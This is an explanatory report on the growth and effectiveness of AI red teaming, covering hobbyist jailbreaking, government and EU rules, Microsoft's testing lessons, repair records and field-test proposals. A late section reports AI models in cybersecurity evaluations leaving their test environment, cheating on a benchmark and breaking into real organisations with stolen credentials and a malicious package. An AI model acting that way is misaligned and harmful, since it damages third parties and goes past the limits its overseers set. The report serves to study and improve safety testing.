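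Most of them attacked chatbots in their own time because they were curious or enjoyed it. Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Some did it for a living, and others wanted to, including one who said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Several mentioned the recognition they got on social media.

Red teaming was also unusually easy to start. Breaking into a phone or a website takes technical knowledge, but anyone who can write a message can attack a chatbot. Most participants outside the professional teams spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack. They learned from one another's posts, and the professionals learned from those posts too. A member of a company red team said the team had built its new methods by doing what Twitter users had been doing for months.

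According to Inie and colleagues, people published failures within hours of each major company releasing a new model. The best-known collections of jailbreaks became a resource for the developers, who urgently needed testers of their own. This is good evidence that public failures sped up hiring. But hobbyists had deliberately produced many of those failures, so informal red teaming caused embarrassing publicity that led companies to do more formal red teaming.

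When asked what they called the activity, six participants said "prompt engineering" and only four said "red teaming", which the researchers then chose as the best description. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) also recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that in November 2022 few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or computer security. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 people took part in the DEF CON event. Some of the growth therefore came from giving an existing hobby a professional name.

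The interviews can't show how common each motive was. Inie and colleagues first approached the people most active online and then asked them to recommend others, which favours enthusiasts who share their results. They also give no numbers for most of their findings, because they wanted to discover the range of motives. The interviews explain how so many skilled volunteers appeared at once, but not why companies later budgeted for the work.

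### Promises, orders and binding rules

The US government took up red teaming after developers and hobbyists had started it. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red teaming for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security, as well as prizes or similar rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

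The promise to red team covered only future models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then available. It did not cover an email assistant that ran on GPT-4, even if the assistant could send invoices.

The commitments mostly confirmed what these companies were already doing internally. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described red teaming as something many AI companies already did. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reports that all of the companies agreed for the first time to let outside experts test their systems before release. Government demand therefore can't explain why internal red teaming began, but it probably helped spread external testing.

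In October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams "most often" do this testing with adversarial methods, and the flaws can include discriminatory output and unforeseen behaviour. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that this definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, since the testing doesn't have to involve an attack. The definition therefore covers accidents such as the clerk's payment to the wrong supplier, as Microsoft's framework does.

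The order also directed the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red teaming and to make developers of the most powerful models report their results. A duty to report test results is weaker than a duty to test, but it still encourages companies to test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The European Union went further. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to carry out and document adversarial testing. The duty has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't require outside testers, and it applies to the model's developer, not to every company that builds a product on the model.

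American measures in 2026 have focused on outside access and oversight. On 2 June, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and "trusted partners" early access to new models. The order doesn't require this and expressly rejects mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government could get access up to 30 days before a wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). Federal agencies had until 1 August to work out the details (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

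Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls this the Trump administration's first direct involvement in testing advanced models before release. But the order relies partly on secret benchmarks, which the National Security Agency could run without red teaming.

Unlike a red team, an auditor compares a company's conduct with a standard, and could confirm that its test records are complete without attacking the model. Feffer and colleagues cite security specialists who warn against treating red teaming as an audit, because people may then share less about the weaknesses they know of. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors but doesn't require them to hire any. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that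 provides for internal controls and an external auditor but can't be enforced in court.

| Measure | What it asks of developers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Internal and external red teaming of future, more powerful models | Promise |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Reports of red team results for the most powerful models | Binding until Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
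| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk | Binding since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's law, January 2026 | A public account of how they use outside assessors | Binding |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Early access for the government | Voluntary |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and an external auditor | Voluntary |

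Only Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires developers to test a model by attacking it. It came too late to explain the papers of 2022, the hobbyists or the first testing tools. The fines came even later, though developers may have started preparing before they had to.

Red teaming appears to have kept growing after Trump revoked Biden's order, which suggests that the growth did not depend heavily on the federal government. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge began about two months after the revocation, and advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled between 2025 and 2026. The published count of papers fell in 2025, but it is too unreliable to settle the matter. This evidence can't rule out a smaller effect, because European law and the companies' own promises remained in place.

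### Customers, insurers and investors

A company that buys an email assistant for its staff has good reason to ask whether anyone has tried to hijack it. If enough buyers ask, vendors will pay for red teaming even without a scandal or a law. The seven companies that signed the 2023 commitments acknowledged a commercial motive by calling robust red teaming essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence. But the commitments are a political document, and they don't show that any customer refused to buy an untested product.

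One participant interviewed by Inie and colleagues wasn't convinced that offensive output mattered much in theory, but he thought it was commercially important for a company that wanted to use a model in customer support.

TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* suggests that the June 2026 order could affect how much business customers trust vendors and what they buy, but the order came years after the growth began. CrowdStrike's purchase of Dreadnode also came late and was at least partly a response to an existing market.

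The evidence that insurers and investors drove the growth is weaker still. An insurer could create demand directly by refusing to cover an email assistant without a red team report, and an investor could do so by making testing a condition of funding. Showing that this happened would require insurance policies, investment contracts or surveys of the people who sign them, and companies rarely publish such contracts. Insurers and investors took an interest in AI while red teaming was growing, but this doesn't show that they caused the growth.

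### An easy way to look responsible

Red teaming may have spread because companies can announce it, define it as they like and keep the results to themselves. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

Feffer and colleagues examined tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude, as well as the DEF CON event. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half of the organisers published specific examples of what they had found, and none published the full cost. Some used crowdworkers for less than an hour at a time, while others gave experts months. They found the same variety of methods in 104 research papers. A company can therefore choose a cheap version and still truthfully say that it has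 red teamed its product.

Majumdar and colleagues also call red teaming "performative" when a company doesn't record the problems it finds, fix them and check the fixes. They think the practice is useful but that people now expect it to solve far more problems than it can. One of them works for Vijil, a company that sells AI testing, so some of this criticism comes from within the industry.

However, Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A company that only wanted good publicity would have little reason to look for such problems in private. Releasing a model after a test doesn't prove that the test was only for publicity either, because the developer may have fixed the worst problems first. The six cases date from 2022 and 2023 and come from public reports, so they can't show how developers make release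 decisions now or what they do privately.

Spending would be a better test of sincerity, but few companies disclose it. Anthropic's 2022 study is a partial exception. Most of its crowdworkers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. At those rates, all 38,961 attacks would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000, not counting researchers' salaries. A company that cares mainly about its reputation could afford that. But such a company would have little reason to publish its methods and the attacks it collected, including many that had worked, as Anthropic did.

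Ganguli and colleagues write that most organisations have strong reasons to keep such findings secret, because they can be offensive or embarrassing. This supports part of the sceptics' argument, since a company gets most of the public credit from announcing a test, while publishing the details mainly creates risks. The wish to look responsible therefore probably explains some of the announcements and the term's popularity. It is a poor explanation for the tools that Microsoft built to get through its own backlog, or for the 2022 studies, which appeared when few people outside the field would have recognised the term.

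### Which causes came first

| Explanation | Earliest evidence | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification | The 2022 papers by Perez and colleagues and Ganguli and colleagues | Helped start the growth |
| Public failures | Tay in 2016, which Perez and colleagues cite | Small part in the start, then sped it up |
| More products with wider powers | Bullwinkel and colleagues' account of Microsoft after 2022 | Sped it up |
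| Government demand | The White House commitments of July 2023 | Sped up external testing |
| Customers | The companies' own statement in July 2023 | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Insurers and investors | None before the growth began | Only coincidence in time |

The lack of a specification ranks first because early researchers gave it as a reason for their work and had no public chatbot to defend. The early date of their work would not be enough to establish a cause. Growth also depended on developers expecting to release such models. DeepMind and Anthropic both described their work as a way to find and reduce harmful behaviour in models, and the experts who tested DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 were working on products.

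The causes that arose after November 2022 are much harder to separate. Within a few months, ChatGPT's success gave millions of people a chatbot to attack, persuaded other companies to release their own and got the attention of governments. Either new products or scandals alone would have increased testing. Microsoft's account points mainly to the number and power of its products, while the interviews point mainly to public failures, but each covers only what its sources could see.

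Budgets would help show whether red teaming grew because companies released more products or because they faced outside pressure. If companies that released many products without a public failure expanded their red teams as much as companies that had a scandal, the number of products would be the better explanation. Spending that rose mainly after bad publicity or before a legal deadline would suggest outside pressure. Microsoft's published totals can't show whether testing increased before or after the trouble with Bing Chat.

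## Whether red teaming makes products safer

A company can spend heavily on red teaming without making its products any safer. Red teaming helps only if testers find real failures, developers fix them, and users suffer less harm as a result. If testers discover that a hostile email can make the clerk's AI assistant forward invoices, the clerk is no safer until the company restricts the assistant's send function. Even then, she benefits only if a scammer would have tried that attack and doesn't find another that works.

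There is strong evidence that red teams find failures, mixed evidence on repairs, and very little evidence linking the testing to less harm.

### Eight lessons from Microsoft

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from testing more than 100 products:

1. Work out what the product can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks.
2. Try simple attacks, which often work as well as mathematically advanced ones.
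3. Don't mistake a benchmark for red teaming.
4. Automate some of the testing to cover more possible failures.
5. Keep people involved, because some judgements require expertise, knowledge of a culture or emotional intelligence.
6. Expect harmful content to be common but hard to measure.
7. Look for old security flaws as well as the new ones that models bring.
8. Don't expect the work to end.

The advice about simple attacks matters most for users because criminals also prefer such attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that may have fooled a program for detecting fake sites. Their creators had mostly used tricks like cropping or stretching a company's logo. A red team that spends months on an elaborate attack may find a real weakness that no scammer would bother to exploit.

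One of the five published case studies involves an application that processes videos with generative AI. The testers found it relied on an outdated video component with a well-known type of flaw. An attacker could upload a malicious file and potentially reach restricted internal systems. The developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. Testing the model alone would have missed this flaw because it was in the conventional software around the model.

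In another case, the testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They described people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They generated 50 images from each description and labelled the people in them by hand. Fifty images are enough to reveal a strong bias but not a slight one. Even if the generator drew men and women as bosses equally often, the share of men would range from about 36% to 64% in 95% of sets of 50. The published account shows four of the images but gives no totals and describes no fix.

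Only one of the five cases, the video application, includes a description of a repair. Microsoft's red team is responsible only for finding weaknesses, and the product teams develop the fixes. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how many failures they found, how many the product teams fixed or how long the fixes took. They are also assessing their own work and chose which cases to publish. Their account is therefore good evidence that red teaming finds failures, but much weaker evidence that companies fix them.

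### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. They don't claim that testing can make a product completely secure, and they cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long input will elicit it. A more realistic goal is to make attacks cost more than they earn.

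Suppose a scammer spends $1,000 developing an attack on the clerk's email assistant and earns an average of $5 for each email he sends. (Both figures are invented.) He breaks even after 200 emails. If the developer fixes the weakness after 100, the scammer loses $500. If the repair takes a year, he can make a large profit. The speed of repairs can therefore matter as much as the number of weaknesses testers find.

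The laboratory experiments support part of this argument. OpenAI's small training experiment with GPT-Red produced a more robust model, although the PIPETTE results suggest that training on many similar attacks protects less well than training on varied ones. Repairs can also create new weaknesses, so Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that attackers and defenders work together continuously, an arrangement called purple teaming.

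They expect prompt injection to follow the path of buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. Programmers never eliminated these errors, but several layers of protection made them much less dangerous. The comparison is plausible for attacks that can be contained by limiting a system's permissions. It is less convincing for a chatbot's harmful advice, because the text itself does the damage and there may be no later step to block.

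### What companies do with the findings

Feffer and colleagues found their six industry exercises by searching for reports and news stories, so they could study only what companies had made public. For the research literature, they searched several paper collections for terms such as "red-teaming" and "jailbreak" and added relevant papers they found in other ways. The industry exercises differed in almost every respect:

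| Aspect | Range across the six exercises |
|---|---|
| Purpose | From a specific risk, such as a threat to national security, to any harmful behaviour |
| Team | Chosen experts, crowdworkers, visitors to an event, or language models |
| Access | Usually the ordinary programming interface. Some experts got versions without safeguards, and automated attackers usually needed the model's internal parameters |
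| Time | From 30–50 minutes per task to six or seven months |
| Disclosure | From no specific examples to a full set of 38,961 attacks |

These choices affected what the testers found. People with little time often returned to kinds of harm that were easy to produce and left harder ones untested. Experts had more time, chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

Feffer and colleagues also argue that researchers spend too much effort on output that may be acceptable in some contexts. They count 69 of the 104 papers as dealing only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 as dealing only with harms that they think everyone would recognise, such as leaked private data. Another 14 covered both kinds, and two covered neither. But harm that depends on context can still be severe. Instructions for reducing a drug dose might help a patient whose doctor has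 approved the change and endanger a patient without that approval.

The complaint about repairs is harder to answer. Companies often gave few details of what they had changed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes were sufficient. Weaknesses mostly persisted after researchers reported jailbreaks to developers. A rare exception was an attack that a team used to get ChatGPT to reveal some of its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to succeed, but only after the team published its paper, 90 days after first notifying the company.

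More recent security cases look better. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak about four months after Aim Security reported it, and OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in about two. One likely reason is that both companies could block the route the data left by, while a jailbreak usually has no single route to block. Developers therefore seem to fix some kinds of failure much more reliably than others.

None of the six exercises led a company to withhold a model. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend withholding a model because it has a conflict of interest, while an outside team can recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Without a record of the repairs, outsiders can't tell whether releasing the models was reasonable.

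### Guidance on reporting

Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. At a minimum, they want a public report to cover:

- the time, money and other resources the exercise used
- whether it met goals that the company had set beforehand
- what the company did about the failures
- which other tests the product underwent

A useful report on the email assistant might state that five testers spent two weeks trying to make it send documents to strangers and succeeded in six of 40 scenarios. The company then required the clerk's approval for new addresses, and when the test was repeated, the attempts succeeded in one scenario. This example is invented, but a buyer could learn much more from a report like it than from a statement that the company had carried out "extensive red teaming".

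Companies can reasonably object that publishing working attacks helps criminals. Feffer and colleagues accept that some details should stay private, but they see little risk in publishing the cost of a test. They also want reports to name the important risks that nobody tested. Companies may welcome clearer rules, since even experienced developers wanted more concrete guidance when NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on red teaming.

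Microsoft offers its own framework as a step towards standard reports. Its case studies list the system, the person the testers imitated, the methods, the weakness and the impact. This makes tests easier to compare, but the list doesn't include the repair or a retest afterwards.

### Failures that a model test can't find

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that most AI red teaming looks for flaws in a finished model and misses failures in the product and the organisation around it. They want red teams to question a project at seven stages, from the original idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a red team might ask whether the clerk's assistant needs to send mail at all. At the last, the team might ask who will delete the assistant's copies of her messages.

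In the Australian Medicare case, OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tips. Testing the model would not have revealed this problem in advance, but a rehearsal in which one organisation tried to warn another might have.

The criticism doesn't apply equally to every company. Microsoft already red-teams complete products, and OpenAI and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told NIST that evaluations should cover both models and whole systems. But Microsoft's published cases start after engineers have built something, when it may be expensive to reconsider the basic design.

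Majumdar and colleagues recommend combining red teaming with ordinary software testing and continuing to monitor products after release. They also support a shared reporting centre that would alert every organisation a flaw might affect. For example, Meta could subscribe to all reports about its Llama models. Such a centre would help because attacks often work on more than one model, as the public competitions showed.

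Their proposal has practical problems, some of which they acknowledge. It requires cooperation between departments that rarely work together, and methods from computer security may not transfer well to models whose answers vary. They also don't test whether their broader approach prevents more failures than the usual one.

Feffer and colleagues complain that red teaming already has no clear limits, and adding seven stages could make this worse. A company can avoid the problem by dividing the work into separate tests, each with its own goal and report. One team might try to hijack the email assistant, and another might rehearse the company's response to stolen invoices. The company can then examine the whole system without calling everything it does "red teaming".

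### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing can itself do harm. In 2026, several AI models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. In these tests, the model acts as an attacker, usually in a closed practice network, and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers often switch off some safeguards to see what the model can do. These tests differ from red teaming a product like the email assistant, but their results help developers decide which safeguards a model needs.

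In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved tests by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

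- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords or similar credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems.
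- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Four days later, it notified Irregular and tried to reach the affected organisations. The two it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed the intrusions. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its original search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar or greater severity.

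Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. After further analysis, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Even a developer that tests its models extensively can therefore miss an important failure.

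Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August. In a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it said that a configuration error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cites an unnamed source who said it changed the company's internal systems. Meta said it was investigating.

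Anthropic set out its own changes at the end of August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and strengthened the isolation of its riskier internal ones. It also built a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the test and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now have to commit to several practices:

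- Keep the test off the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Make sure the task has a solution, because a model that can't finish it may look elsewhere.
- Tell the model which targets and actions the test allows, and phrase the limits as instructions.
- Monitor the model throughout, and stop the run if it goes beyond those limits.

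The outside tests have since resumed. Anthropic also added a test that simulates the conditions of the incidents. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That rate is still too high for Anthropic to rely on the models' training alone.

These practices are one company's requirements for its own partners. In an August letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing and containment standards and a duty to disclose such events.

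### Distress and legal risk

Red teaming can also harm the people who do it. Testers may spend their days reading violent or abusive material that ordinary users rarely see. In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone who intended to harm themselves. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers need mental health resources and ways to step away from such work. Majumdar and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity.

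Neither group measures how common these problems are. Automation can reduce some of the testers' exposure, since language models are fairly good at recognising obvious hate speech or sexual content. They are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think only people can judge how a distressed user might take an ambiguous reply. The testers who remain may therefore see fewer messages but a higher proportion of difficult ones.

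Outside researchers face another risk because they may need to break a product's rules to test it. After researchers got ChatGPT to reveal training data, OpenAI changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. Anyone who repeats the experiment without permission, even to check the fix, now breaks those terms. A researcher could lose an account or face legal action, especially if the test exposes another person's data.

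Majumdar and colleagues recommend "safe harbor" protection, under which researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules don't face punishment. A developer might worry that criminals would claim the same protection, just as hackers have told Gemini that they were taking part in a contest. Clear conditions can reduce this problem, such as requiring researchers to use their own accounts, avoid real users' data and report flaws privately. A developer can promise not to take action itself, but that promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the researcher reaches by accident.

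### Measuring the effect on users

Even a complete record of repairs wouldn't show that users suffer less harm. Suppose an email assistant has ten weaknesses that are equally easy to exploit, and the developer fixes six. Scammers may switch to the other four, so the number of stolen invoices could fall by much less than 60%. But if the developer fixes the cause of most accidental mix-ups of bank details, most of those mix-ups should disappear, because nobody is trying to cause them.

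*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes field tests that could help. Hundreds or thousands of people would use an AI system over days or weeks in a protected environment. Researchers would randomly assign them to different conditions, conceal the assignments where possible, and record both the system's answers and what people did with them.

Researchers could test the email assistant by giving half of a group of office workers the version from before a red team's repairs and the other half the repaired version. Both groups would handle the same simulated mailbox, including some hostile messages and easily confused invoices. The researchers would count wrong payments, leaked documents and completed tasks. Completed tasks matter because a repair that makes the assistant refuse ordinary requests might push workers towards a less safe tool.

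The necessary size of the study depends on how common the harm is. If $p_1$ is the share of users harmed without the repairs and $p_2$ the share harmed with them, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the repairs cut the share of users who make a wrong payment from 10% to 5%, the study would need about 430 people per group. If they cut a rare harm from one user in 10,000 to one in 20,000, it would need about 470,000 per group. A field test can therefore measure common mistakes, but only a large provider would have enough users to measure the rarest harms.

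A provider that has to introduce a repair gradually anyway could choose at random which customers get it early and compare them with the rest until everyone has it. Delaying an urgent repair for the experiment would be wrong. The provider would also have to search its records for harm, because the victim of an attack like EchoLeak might never report anything. If scammers move from protected customers to unprotected ones, the comparison will exaggerate the benefit.

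Such a study would measure the effect of the repairs, but the developer might have found the same weaknesses through ordinary testing. A company with many products could isolate the effect of red teaming by randomly assigning some products to it and spending the same amount on other tests for the rest. Microsoft has enough products to try this, but with 100 very different products, chance differences between the two groups could easily hide a modest benefit.

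Schwartz and colleagues present a proposal and report no completed trial. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Feffer and colleagues compare harm among users of tested and untested products. GAO's covert test showed what four chatbots would do for a determined user, but not whether earlier red teaming had prevented anything. Researchers comparing tested and untested products would probably find it easiest to start with accidental errors, because these are more common than successful attacks in most offices and don't involve a scammer who could change tactics during the study.
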